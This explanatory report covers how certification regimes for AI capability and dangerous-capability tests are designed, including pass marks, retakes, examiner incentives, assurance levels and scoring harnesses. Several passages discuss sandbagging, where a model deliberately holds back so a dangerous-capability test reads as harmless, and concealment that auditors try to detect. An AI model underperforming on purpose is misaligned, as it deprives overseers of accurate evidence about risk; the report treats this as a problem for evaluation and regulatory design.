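# Designing Certification Regimes for High-Stakes Evaluation of AI Capabilities

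## What certification is and why developers look for an easier route

In certification, an independent body examines something against a stated requirement and publicly vouches for the result. Aircraft designs, household appliances and factory management systems all go through some form of it. Governments and companies now want to extend it to artificial intelligence, and in particular to whether an AI system is good enough for a job or capable enough to be dangerous. A certification regime is the set of rules for these examinations. The rules determine which system the examiner tests, on which tasks and when, how often the developer may try again, and what a pass permits. Each of these rules can give the developer or the examiner a reason to prefer an easier assessment.

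### The basic terms

A certificate is a formal statement by an examiner that a named system or organisation met a stated requirement on a stated date. The examiner is the body that runs or judges the test and issues or refuses the certificate. Laws use other names for the examiner, including auditor, notified body and independent verification organisation.

The formal vocabulary of certification comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) defines certification as "third-party attestation". An attestation is a statement, following a decision, that the object fulfils specified requirements. A third party is independent of whoever provides the object and has no interest in it as a user. Under a note in the standard, an outside body that acts on the provider's behalf and under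 its control still counts as the first party. An assessment by an outside firm is therefore not independent if the AI developer controls the firm.

Accreditation is official approval of an examiner's competence, impartiality and consistency. It does not assess any particular AI system, and in many fields it is optional. ISO, which writes standards but does not issue certificates, advises buyers to check for accreditation but notes that an unaccredited body may still be reputable.

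"Evaluation" and "audit" are also often used loosely to mean certification. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of AI systems and of the organisations that operate them. It uses "audit" for a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's records, technologies and claims to give assurance that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets the applicable standards. Either can end with just a report, whereas certification also requires a decision to pass or refuse. *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), by the US telecommunications agency NTIA, accordingly treats independent evaluation as a prerequisite for certification.

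That decision can go wrong in two ways. A false pass certifies a system that does not meet the requirement, and a false fail refuses one that does. Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues (2021), in *AI Certification*, add a separate kind of failure, in which the examiner applies the criteria correctly but the criteria do not serve the programme's purpose.

### What follows from a certificate

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. A certificate has consequences, unlike a benchmark score, which a developer can publish, promote or ignore.

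Certification may be a condition of release. NTIA describes this as a form of licensing and considers it impractical to require for every AI system, though some commenters wanted it for high-risk models. Certification may also offer legal protection. Under laws California adopted in September 2026, developers need no audit to do business in the state, but having one can help reduce their liability for harm, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Certification may also help developers win contracts. The Certification Working Group's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024) names government purchasing as one of the most important sources of demand, and Brundage and colleagues expect insurers to offer better terms to businesses that build on audited models.

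These benefits depend on a statute, purchasing rule or insurance policy that attaches them to the certificate. According to ISO/IEC's vocabulary, a statement of conformity provides no contractual or legal guarantee by itself. Whoever writes the statute, rule or policy decides how much is at stake in the test.

Cihon and colleagues, drawing on the management literature, argue that failing an assessment should seriously damage the applicant's reputation or market power, because otherwise applicants adopt the criteria in name only. That seems right, but the more a developer stands to lose by failing, the more reason it has to seek an easier test. Lowering the stakes would reduce gaming, but it would also reduce the certificate's effect on what developers do. The designer of a high-stakes regime should therefore assume that developers will look for the easier route.

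For now, most testing of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems, is voluntary or rests on very new law. Brundage and colleagues found at the end of 2025 that participation was voluntary and concentrated among a few developers. The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, works through voluntary agreements (Hatheway, *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, 2026). Six technology companies signed an accord at the White House on 29 September 2026 that commits them to outside auditors or evaluators, but it imposes no penalties and establishes no government certification process, according to National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*. Illinois went further in July 2026 by requiring an annual independent audit of the largest developers, but the requirement begins only in 2028. The profession meant to carry out these audits does not yet exist,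 according to an opinion piece in The Korea Times, *Illinois ordered an audit of AI developers. Who will do it?* (2026).

### Two directions of incentive

A capability evaluation measures what an AI system can and cannot do. Following earlier work, *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) notes that people use these evaluations for two different decisions. Developers and regulators use them to decide whether a system is safe to deploy, and organisations that might adopt the system use them to decide whether it can take over a task.

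A developer wants a high score on a competence test, because a pass shows that the system can do the job, but it may want a low score on a dangerous-capability test, because a high one brings restrictions. The same rule can therefore do harm in one regime and good in the other, for example a rule that the developer may repeat the test and the examiner keeps the best score.

Suppose an insurer buys only certified claims-handling systems. One developer's system falls short of the requirement, but it passes the test one time in five because of a lucky selection of tasks. If the attempts are independent, the chance that it passes at least once in two attempts is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. A rule that allows a second attempt therefore nearly doubles the risk of a false pass, and the developer will gladly pay for that attempt.

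Now suppose the test measures whether a model can break into a computer network, and a score above the bar requires the developer to restrict the model's release. The model has the ability but shows it in only one run out of five. Under the same rule of keeping the highest score, two attempts reveal the ability with probability 0.36 instead of 0.2. The rule now protects the public, and the developer would prefer to stop after one run. If the examiner kept the lowest score instead, restrictions would apply only if both runs revealed the ability, which has probability 0.2² = 0.04. A designer who copies a retake rule from professional examinations into a dangerous-capability regime, or the other way round, may get the opposite of the intended effect.

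The two kinds of test also differ because weakness is easier to fake than strength. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (2026) analyses a formal model in which an AI system can certify any capability below its own but none above it. In that model, passing a hard test proves that a system has at least the capability tested, but failing does not prove that it lacks that capability. In practice, luck and leaked answers make a pass less conclusive. A low score is harder still to interpret, because it may come from an incapable model but may equally come from poor tools, too little computing time or too little elicitation, which is the effort an examiner puts into drawing out a system's best performance. The model may also hold back, which researchers call sandbagging. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) warns that such underperformance distorts later decisions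 about deployment and governance.

Developers tend to want low scores, but there are exceptions. In 2026, Anthropic chose to withhold its Mythos model because of cybersecurity risks, which Hatheway cites as evidence of how much currently depends on the discretion of a few executives. Developers can also have conflicting incentives on some tests. A company that sells a tool for finding security flaws wants customers to see a high score, but may want a regulator to see a low one on very similar tasks.

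### More chances, or a lower bar

The easier routes give a developer either more chances to meet the same standard or a lower standard to meet. To get more chances, it may retake the test, submit many slightly different variants of one system and keep the one that scores highest by chance, or go to a second examiner after a refusal. The standard is lower when the developer gets an easier version of the test, a lenient examiner, or a favorable test date, such as the week before a harder version comes into force.

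A developer that makes several attempts and counts only the best can pass by luck, even if each attempt is fair. *Explain Your Code* (2026) describes a similar effect in a course with 247 students, where scores on AI-run examinations rose on retakes. The study does not treat the rise as evidence of improvement, since students mostly retook an examination after a bad result, and bad results are partly due to chance. With a lower bar, the system may pass on every attempt without luck, because the developer has chosen conditions under which it would. Brundage and colleagues report that AI developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that draw on non-public information.

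Extra chances and easier tests need different remedies. An examiner can deal with extra chances by recording every attempt and adjusting for the number. This doesn't correct for an easier test, where the remedy is to stop the party that benefits from choosing the version, examiner or date. A second examiner who is equally strict only gives the developer another chance, while a more lenient one also makes the test easier.

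On a dangerous-capability test, an "easier route" is whatever makes the low score more likely, and most of the moves turn round.

| Choice | What helps the developer on a competence test | What helps it on a dangerous-capability test |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attempts | Many, with the best score counting | One, or several with the lowest score counting |
| Variant of the system | The luckiest of many | The one that looks weakest |
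| Test version | Easy tasks, good tools, a large computing budget | Hard tasks, poor tools, a small computing budget |
| Examiner | One who marks generously | One who puts little effort into elicitation |
| Date | Before a harder version applies | Before anyone has found better ways to draw out the ability |

Few of these moves are cheating in themselves. ISO's first suggestion to companies that want a certificate is to evaluate several certification bodies, which is sensible when they are comparing price and expertise. A developer that failed through bad luck can fairly ask for another attempt, and one that submits five variants may really have five products. A rule that depends on motive is hard to write, so a regime does better to limit what developers can gain from these moves.

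### The examiner's own incentives

An examiner also has a stake in the result, most obviously the fee. Evaluators sign contracts with the companies whose products they evaluate, and Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind the state's registry of AI auditors, sees this as a conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues fear a repeat of the "rubber stamping" they find in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis, and they note that bias towards a paying client can be unconscious.

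Access can matter even to an examiner that takes no fee. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) explain in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* that developers decide who can test their models and in what form, and that researchers who depend on industry resources face implicit pressure to avoid findings that could jeopardise their future access. According to The Korea Times, many specialised evaluation labs have research relationships with the companies they would examine. The strength of the pressure depends on the examiner's other sources of support. Buck, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood, writes on LessWrong that losing official relationships with developers would be a nuisance for Redwood but would not threaten its existence.

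Buck also describes a choice facing every assessor of a secretive company. If the assessor fills the gaps with its best guess, a company that performs worse than people expect benefits from disclosing nothing. If the assessor assumes the worst, the company can tell its staff and the public that the assessor is ill-informed. AI Lab Watch, a project that grades AI companies on safety, rated Google poorly on security because Google had disclosed little, and some people at Google DeepMind then called the ratings less credible. A certification regime has an advantage over a public scorecard here because it can make disclosure a condition of the certificate.

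Pressure to finish quickly adds to the incentives that fees create. A developer with a launch date prefers an examiner who finishes early, and an examiner who charges by the job earns more by working faster. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred specialists work full-time on frontier AI safety evaluation, and they warn that rules which suddenly increase demand for audits may encourage auditors to rush out poor ones.

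Underwriters Laboratories, which began testing electrical products in Chicago in 1894, shows that manufacturers will pay for a strict examiner when buyers avoid products without its mark. Concern for its reputation should therefore keep an examiner strict, but only if its mistakes are discovered. Cihon and colleagues distinguish qualities that outsiders can detect after repeated observation, such as bias, from those that only insiders can see, such as how thoroughly a developer tested its system. When an examiner wrongly passes a system on one of these hidden qualities, the mistake may go unnoticed for years, whereas a developer notices a refusal the same day and can take its business elsewhere.

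The problem is worse on a dangerous-capability test, where an examiner can be lenient just by doing less work, even if it grades every run correctly. Fewer runs and weaker tools cost less, please the client and produce a lower score, which outsiders cannot distinguish from a harmless model's.

### The running example

For example, a regime might require a system to succeed on at least 90% of tasks of a certain kind, such as customer-service requests. For each attempt, the examiner draws 100 tasks at random from a large bank, marks each as a success or a failure, and issues a certificate if the system succeeds on 90 or more.

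Two systems apply for certification. The strong one would succeed on 95% of the tasks in the full bank, which meets the requirement, while the weak one would succeed on 85%, which does not. Each attempt uses only 100 tasks, so a system can score above or below its true rate depending on which tasks are drawn. The weak system might score 90 and the strong one 89. How often the weak system passes or the strong one fails depends on the pass mark and the number of tasks, both of which the designer chooses.

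The weak system's developer can use either group of easier routes. It can ask for another attempt with 100 fresh tasks, which gives the system a second chance to pass by luck while its true success rate stays at 85%. Or it can ask for a version with easier tasks, on which the same system succeeds 92% of the time. The system will then usually pass, because its average score is above the pass mark, but it still fails the requirement that the certificate is supposed to attest. The strong system's developer can also benefit from a retake and has a better claim to one, but after a failed test the examiner sees only a score below 90 and cannot tell which system produced it.

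## Deciding what is certified and where to set the pass mark

In the running example the examiner tests "a system", and a designer has to say exactly what that word includes. The core of an AI system is a model, stored as a file of numbers called weights. The developer adds written instructions, tools such as a database search, and filters that block some requests or answers. Customers use all of this together as a product, and the developer has its own rules for testing, securing and releasing what it builds. A certificate can cover the weights, the model with its tools and safeguards, the product, or the developer's practices.

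### What each object leaves uncovered

Weights are the easiest object to identify, because an examiner can record a digital fingerprint of the file and check it later. But Brundage and colleagues list settings that can change a system's behaviour while its weights stay the same, including its instructions, its filters, the sources it searches, its memory and the rules that route requests between models. A developer could obtain a certificate for its weights and then connect them to an out-of-date database of refund rules.

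A certificate for the model with its tools and safeguards covers these settings, but only in the combination the examiner tested, which may differ from the one customers get. A system can also be unsafe even when each part is safe on its own. For example, a model that refuses harmful requests in an ordinary chat may still do harm when other software chains many of its actions together.

The product is closest to what a buyer cares about, but certifying only the product leaves out everything the company doesn't sell to the public, such as internal research models, previews for partners and versions made for one customer. Brundage and colleagues call this "portfolio blindness". Certifying only the product also leaves out the security of the weights. A thief who copies the weights gets the model without the product's filters, and at least two frontier companies have lost research secrets to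 theft.

A certificate for the developer's practices covers all of its models, including ones it has yet to build, but includes no score for any of them. Brundage and colleagues consider the company as a whole the best level for drawing confident conclusions about risk. Certifying the company is too indirect a test of competence, however, because a well-run company can still release a poor product. An insurer buying claims-handling software, for example, wants to know whether that particular software handles claims.

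What should be certified depends on what the certificate permits. A competence certificate that lets a developer sell a product should cover the product as sold. In a dangerous-capability test, the examiner should switch off the model's safeguards, because they can fail and anyone who steals the model can remove them. If the certificate permits public release only while the filters stay on, the examiner has to test the filters as well. The regime should specify what is tested, because a developer given the choice will submit its best-behaved system. The certificate should name the model version, instructions, tools and filters it covers. The regime has to decide separately which later changes end the certificate.

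### How deeply the examiner looks

Two examiners can test the same object and justify very different degrees of confidence. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to distinguish these degrees. At higher levels, auditors take less on trust from the company.

| Level | Time and access | What auditors can detect | What can escape them | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
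| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of one system, some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in policies and safeguards | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to model internals, training logs, staff interviews | Sloppy practice; selective reporting of good results | Problems outside the sampled areas; long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
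| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models, continuous monitoring | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Compromised monitoring equipment; collusion among several parties | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

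Brundage and colleagues attach "very high uncertainty" to the cost estimates. In January 2026 they judged that auditors could already work at AAL-1, expected AAL-2 to become practical by the middle of the year, and considered AAL-4 not yet feasible. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

An assurance level is separate from a pass mark, since auditors at AAL-4 might conclude with great confidence that a company's safeguards are very poor. The level still matters to the pass mark, because every calculation below assumes that the examiner tested the system the developer will release. Auditors largely take the company's word for this at AAL-1 and check it at AAL-2.

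AAL-1 suits competence tests better than dangerous-capability tests. A developer that wants a high score on a competence test will help the examiner elicit its system's best performance. On a dangerous-capability test, the typical AAL-1 conclusion is that a few weeks of testing found no evidence of the ability, which is also what weak elicitation would produce. A regime that lifts restrictions because of a low score should require at least AAL-2, where auditors look for sandbagging and can use the model's internals to do so.

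### Errors in a single attempt

The running example uses 100 tasks and a pass mark of 90. If the draws are independent, the number of successes follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in 100 tosses of a biased coin. The weak system then passes about 10% of the time, and the strong system fails about 1% of the time.

| Test | Weak system (85%) passes | Strong system (95%) fails |
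|---|---|---|
| 100 tasks, pass mark 90 | 9.9% | 1.1% |
| 100 tasks, pass mark 92 | 2.7% | 6.3% |
| 400 tasks, pass mark 360 | 0.2% | 0.001% |

Raising the pass mark to 92% makes a weak system less likely to pass but a strong one more likely to fail. Keeping the mark at 90% and drawing 400 tasks instead of 100 makes both errors less likely. The weak system's score typically differs from its true rate by about 3.6 percentage points on 100 tasks and 1.8 on 400, so it is much less likely to gain five points by luck. This improvement depends on the extra tasks being really different. If the task bank contains the same refund request in four wordings, 400 tasks may be little more informative than 100.

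A longer test helps much less with systems close to the requirement. A system with a true rate of 89% falls short, but it passes about 45% of the time on 100 tasks and about 29% of the time on 400. No test of practical length can reliably separate 89.9% from 90.1%. The designer should decide how far below the requirement a system must be before certifying it would do real damage, and then make the test long enough to fail systems that weak.

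### Proving that failures are rare

Some uses require failures to be much rarer than one in ten. If a system has a true failure rate of p, the probability that it completes n independent trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit of roughly 3/n on the failure rate, at 95% confidence. A system that completes a hundred trials without failing could therefore still have a failure rate of about 3%.

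The formula can also be solved for the number of trials a test needs. An examiner needs 2,995 trials without a failure to support a claimed failure rate of at most 1 in 1,000, and 29,956 for at most 1 in 10,000. If the rules allow one failure, the 1-in-1,000 claim requires about 4,700 trials.

These tests can also reject good systems. A system that fails on average once in 10,000 trials fails a tenth as often as a requirement of 1 in 1,000 allows, but it still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 2,995 trials and losing its certificate.

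The same arithmetic applies to a dangerous-capability test in which the model never succeeds. A model that fails in all 100 attempts to break into a network might still have a success rate as high as 3%. At that rate, an attacker who could run it 1,000 times would expect about 30 break-ins.

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a two-stage certificate for rare failures that separates the political decision from the measurement. First, a public authority sets the highest acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs to which it applies. The developer then uses statistical tools to calculate an upper limit on the system's failure rate over that range, and the system passes if this limit is no higher than the authority's figure. Neither stage requires access to the model's internals.

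Setting the figure publicly before testing is the stronger half of the proposal, because it stops a developer from deciding afterwards that its result was acceptable. The measurement is less convincing. Levy and Perl use an automatic braking system as their example and borrow a target from aviation of one failure in a billion operating hours. They take a photograph of a pedestrian, make many small random changes to it, and record how close the model comes to a wrong answer each time. They fit a bell curve to these readings and estimate the chance of a failure from its tail. They then average over many photographs and add a safety margin using Hoeffding's inequality, a standard formula for sampling error.

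Levy and Perl note that a developer can work out the necessary sample size in advance, but they don't give one. At 99% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 2 × 10¹⁸ photographs for a margin of one in a billion, even if none of them shows any risk of failure. Counting clean trials directly requires 4.6 billion. For a single photograph, the bell curve avoids such large samples only by assuming that very rare errors follow the same pattern as common ones. In one check on altered text, the method's estimates came within 0.17 percentage points of the true value. That is good accuracy for a rate of 94%, but the error is more than a million times the braking target. The braking case is a proof of concept, and Levy and Perl list certification of a deployed system as future work.

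Both ways of measuring also assume that the test inputs resemble the inputs the system will receive in use. Suppose a system fails on 1 in 1,000 inputs from the test range. If 2% of real inputs are of a kind the test left out, and the system fails on a tenth of those, its overall failure rate is 0.98 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.1, or about 3 in 1,000, which is about three times the certified rate. More trials from the test range would not reveal the increase. Levy and Perl accept that a material shift in use invalidates the certified figure. They also exclude deliberate attacks, so the method is unsuitable for most dangerous-capability tests, because a person misusing a model searches for inputs that work.

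With language models, small changes to text often break the bell-curve assumption. Levy and Perl cite work in which minor rewording made leading models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5% to 20% of the time. For a customer-service system, it is more practical to sample real requests, publish how the examiner chose them and claim only the failure rate that the number of trials supports.

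### When a weak applicant applies

The pass mark affects both who passes and who applies. Let a be the probability that a system passes, V the value of the certificate to its developer, and c the cost of applying. A developer that cares only about average profit applies when aV exceeds c.

For the weak system, a is about 10%. If the certificate is worth $500 million and an application costs $5 million, the developer can expect $50 million from applying, or $45 million after costs. Applying is therefore well worth it, even if the developer knows its system falls short. If 50 such developers apply, about five will get certificates.

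The same test deters the same developer in a smaller market. If a certificate is worth $20 million there, a 10% chance of getting one is worth $2 million, which doesn't cover the cost. A fixed error rate therefore deters least where certificates are most valuable, and those are often the cases where a false pass would do the most damage.

To keep the weak developer out of the $500 million market, the designer must reduce its chance of passing to below c/V, which here is 1%. With 100 tasks, that requires a pass mark of 94, which the strong system fails to reach 23% of the time. With 400 tasks, the pass mark can stay at 90%. The weak system's chance of passing then falls to 0.2%, so its application has an expected value of about $1 million, less than the $5 million it costs, while the strong system almost never fails. Raising the cost of applying above $50 million would also deter the weak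 developer, but it would exclude every good product worth less than that. These figures assume one attempt, and allowing retakes increases a.

### Letting the reward grow with the evidence

*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) studies this problem in drug approval. In its opening example, a company pays $10 million for a trial that approves 5% of ineffective drugs and 80% of effective ones. If approval brings $100 million, a company that knows its drug is ineffective loses $5 million on average by running the trial, so it has no reason to run one. If approval brings $1 billion, the same company gains $40 million on average. With 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, the same test would then produce a pool of approved drugs of which 56% are ineffective.

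Bates and colleagues also apply the calculation to simplified versions of the US Food and Drug Administration's rules, assuming trials cost $50 million. When the agency requires two successful trials, a placebo has about a 0.06% chance of approval, and submitting one loses money on average even if approval would bring in $10 billion. If one success out of two trials is enough, the chance rises to almost 5%, and submitting the placebo has an expected profit of $444 million. They say this second rule is looser than the agency's usual practice, though the agency has approved a drug on such evidence.

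Their remedy is to make the size of the reward depend on the strength of the evidence. The developer pays a fee, takes the test and receives a licence to earn up to a certain amount. The regulator accepts any formula for that amount under which a developer with an inadequate product can expect to earn no more than the fee. Such a formula is the fee multiplied by an e-value, a measure of evidence whose average is at most 1 when the product is inadequate.

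An e-value for the running example starts at 1. The examiner multiplies it by 0.95/0.90 for every success and by 0.05/0.10 for every failure. For a system with a true success rate of 90%, the e-value stays the same on average, and for a weaker system it tends to fall. With a fee of $5 million, a score of 90 out of 100 earns a licence worth about $0.6 million, a score of 95 earns $27 million and a score of 98 earns $250 million. A system that scores 95% over 400 tasks reaches an e-value of nearly 800, enough for a licence covering the whole $500 million market. A developer with a weak system can still get a lucky score, but on average its licence will be worth no more than the fee.

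By contrast, *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) points out that with an ordinary certificate, the profit from a lucky pass is limited only by the size of the market, however weak the evidence.

In practice the scheme may look much like an ordinary test. Bates and colleagues show that a developer who may pick any acceptable formula, and cares only about average profit, will choose one that gives full access above some score and none below it. Its false-pass rate equals the fee divided by the value of full access, the same c/V as before. The idea is older than their paper. *A model of multiple hypothesis testing* (2021) credits Tetenov with proving in 2016 that a regulator gets the best worst-case result exactly when inadequate applicants cannot expect to recover their costs. A later paper by Bates and his co-authors, *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science*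 (2023), recommends a stricter rate of about a quarter of c/V. In the running example that is 0.25%, which the 400-task test just meets.

A regulator can also expand a licence in stages. In the scheme from *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026), a developer gathers evidence over time and can stop when it likes. An inadequate product has at most a 1 in 10 chance of ever reaching an e-value of 10, and at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever reaching 100. For a fee of $5 million, the regulator could therefore grant a $25 million licence at 10 and a further $250 million at 100. For an inadequate product, each step grants at most $2.5 million on average, so the two together average no more than the fee.

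These schemes require the regulator to limit what a developer earns, which the Food and Drug Administration, for example, does not do. They also assume that applicants do not seek risk. A cautious developer with a weak system will also choose not to apply, though Bates and colleagues note that some cautious developers with good products may do the same. But a start-up about to run out of money may apply even if it expects to lose money by doing so, because it has little left to lose.

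A designer who cannot limit revenue can still use c/V. One option is to estimate what the certificate is worth to the most ambitious applicant and make the test long enough for that case. Another is to limit how widely a newly certified system may be sold until more evidence comes in.

### Why checklists are harder to enforce

Most regimes will have several requirements. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) examines when a regulator can screen AI providers perfectly, so that every non-compliant provider prefers to stay out and every compliant one prefers to apply. The paper describes each provider by its evidence distribution, which is how often its system would produce each possible test result. Its theorem states that perfect screening is possible if and only if the set of non-compliant evidence distributions is closed and convex.

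A set is convex if blending any two of its members always gives another member. If the set of failing systems is convex, a provider cannot combine two of them into a passing one by choosing between them at random for each request. A set is closed if it includes its own boundary. The failing set is closed if the requirement is "more than 90%", because exactly 90% fails, but not if it is "at least 90%".

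A single requirement for overall success is convex, in the sense that a blend of two systems that fail it also fails. If one system succeeds on 85% of tasks and another on 88%, the blend's success rate lies between the two, still below the pass mark.

Suppose the regulator now requires success on more than 90% of refund requests and, separately, more than 90% of complaints. System G succeeds on 99% of refunds and 86% of complaints, and system H succeeds on 86% of refunds and 99% of complaints, so neither complies. A service that picks G or H with equal probability for each request succeeds on 92.5% of both kinds, so it complies. Its expected reward from a single graded task is the average of G's and H's. If the regulator sets rewards so that neither G nor H would recover the fee on average, the blend wouldn't either, and a compliant provider stays out. Any rewards that make the blend profitable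 also make at least one of the two non-compliant systems profitable.

Checklists usually have this problem because failing any one item makes a provider non-compliant. The non-compliant set is therefore a union of sets, one for each item, and a blend of members from different sets can fall outside all of them.

Singh and colleagues suggest two ways around this problem. A regulator can treat every blend of failing systems as failing too. In the example, the success rates on refunds and complaints would have to average more than 95%, so a system with 94% on each would fail even though it meets both written requirements. Or the regulator can replace the checklist with a weighted average. With equal weights and a pass mark of 90%, a system with 99% on refunds and 82% on complaints would pass, despite having the kind of imbalance the separate requirements were meant to prevent.

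The theorem is less of an obstacle in practice than it sounds, because its basic form treats the evidence as a single result, while an examiner can use a long test to distinguish the blend from either of its parts. With enough independent refund and complaint tasks, the examiner can test each requirement separately and nearly always refuse G and H and pass the 92.5% service. The difficulty remains for systems that only just meet several requirements at once.

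Singh and colleagues treat blending as a way to get round a regulation without improving the underlying models. In their simulation, a provider mixed three prohibited patterns of results and obtained a licence from a regulator that checked for each pattern separately. Whether a blend is a loophole depends on what the regulator requires. A customer of the 92.5% service gets 92.5% on both kinds of request. If the regulator objects because it wants every model to be sound, it should certify each model individually.

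The result also assumes that providers know how their systems would perform and compare the expected reward with the fee, and that the regulator can adjust the reward to the evidence. These assumptions fit competence tests fairly well, but they fit dangerous-capability tests badly because the evidence distribution reflects only what a system shows. A model that holds back produces the same results as a harmless one, so it counts as compliant under the theorem.

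### Weighing the errors and fixing the threshold in advance

The best pass mark also depends on how harmful each error is. *Optimising the Trade-Off Between Type I and Type II Errors* (2024) describes a proposal by Mudge and colleagues to choose the error rate that minimises a weighted sum of the two kinds of mistake. In the running example, with 100 tasks and equal numbers of weak and strong applicants, this approach gives a pass mark of 91 if both errors are equally harmful. The mark rises to 93 if a false pass is ten times as harmful as a false fail, and drops to 89 in the reverse case.

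This calculation treats the pool of applicants as fixed, but the pass mark affects who applies. At a mark of 93, the weak system passes 1.2% of the time, which is enough to attract its developer in the $500 million market. At 94, the developer doesn't apply, so there are no false passes from such systems. Bates and colleagues make the same criticism of a well-known cost-benefit study of drug trials, which recommended error rates of up to 30% for some drugs without considering who would then apply. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025) includes the applicant's response in the choice of threshold and tests its model against public data on drug approvals.

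A false pass on a competence test usually does the most harm to customers, who may notice poor work and stop using the product. A false fail keeps a useful system off the market. The balance between these harms depends on the job, since a wrong answer about a refund is easier to correct than a wrong dose of medicine.

On a dangerous-capability test, a developer passes by scoring low, and a false pass releases a dangerous model. The harm falls on people who never chose to use the model, and a developer that has published the weights cannot recall them. A false fail restricts a harmless model, which is expensive for the developer, but further testing can correct the error. A false pass will usually do far more harm, which favours a stricter regime with a lower maximum passing score. *Statistical Significance Revisited* (2026) finds the same pattern for devices on which a high reading indicates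 a fault, where the best cut-off falls as the loss from passing a faulty device rises.

The regime should fix the threshold before anyone sees a score. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out 28 criteria for how developers report benchmark tests of chemical and biological abilities. For full credit on one of them, a report must give and justify the score ranges that would indicate that a dangerous ability is present or absent, and disclose whether the evaluators set those ranges before or after running the test. Another covers what findings would prove the report's conclusions wrong, and whether the developer registered these conditions in advance.

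STREAM grades the quality of reporting, so a report on a dangerous model can score highly. Its criterion on score ranges requires only disclosure, so a developer that chose its threshold after seeing the result can earn full credit by saying so. A certification regime should require the examiner to lodge the threshold with a third party before the test begins.

McCaslin and colleagues give an example of a well-reported threshold. It uses a multiple-choice test on laboratory problems, which is easier than helping with real laboratory work and on which science undergraduates score 60%. A score below 60% is strong evidence that a model lacks expert-level ability. A score of 60% or more is only weak evidence of that ability and leads to further testing. Using an easy test reduces the earlier difficulty with low scores, because failing it is stronger evidence of inability than failing a hard one,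 provided that the examiner made a real effort to get the model to succeed.

A dangerous-capability regime may need three outcomes: clearance, restriction and more testing. The rules should state beforehand what the developer may do during further testing. If the developer may release the model in the meantime, an inconclusive score has the same effect as a pass, and the developer has an incentive to prolong the testing.

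## Choosing which version of the test counts

A success rate such as 85% depends on both the system and the test version, although the calculations so far treated it as a fact about the system alone. A test version is a particular set of tasks with its harness, computing budget and scoring rule. The harness is the software that presents tasks to a model, gives it tools and memory, and records its answers. Changing any part of the test version can turn a fail into a pass while the system stays the same.

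### The parts of a test version

Even a small correction to the tasks can change how models compare. *LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) gives the example of a well-known set of school mathematics problems that researchers cleaned up. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 405B had made the same number of errors on the original set, but on the cleaned set Llama made eight times as many as Claude.

Tools and computing budget matter just as much. In the running example, a customer-service system can look up a parcel's location if it has access to the order database, but can only guess otherwise. The budget limits how long the system can reason or how many steps it can take, so a tight budget makes it fail tasks it would complete with a larger one.

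The harness may also give the system several tries at each task. Suppose the weak system gets two tries at each request and passes if either works. If its failures are independent, its success rate rises from 85% to 1 − 0.15² = 97.75%, well above the requirement. If both tries must work, the strong system drops from 95% to 0.95² = 90.25% and barely qualifies. In practice, the success rate will usually change less, because a system that misreads a refund rule once will probably misread it again.

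Finally, the scoring rule defines success. Suppose the strong system handles 95% of requests correctly but is rude in 7% of those correct replies. The system qualifies if the examiner ignores rudeness, but not if a rude reply counts as a failure, because its success rate is then 0.95 × 0.93, or about 88%.

### Two official scores for one model

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small puzzle games played on a grid of coloured cells. Players get no rules or stated goal and must work out both by acting. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people can solve every game, while the best frontier model scored 0.5% when the benchmark came out in March. The score for each level is the human baseline number of actions divided by the system's number, squared, so a system that takes twice as many actions gets 25%.

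In September 2026 the foundation tested OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, under two harnesses and at six levels of reasoning effort. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
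| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With a pass mark of 90%, Astra would fail at every effort level on the Standard harness and pass at every level on the Provider Adapter. The commonly quoted scores, 62.7% on Standard and 99.9% on the Provider Adapter, are each the highest of six, and each comes from a single run because ARC Prize does not average across runs.

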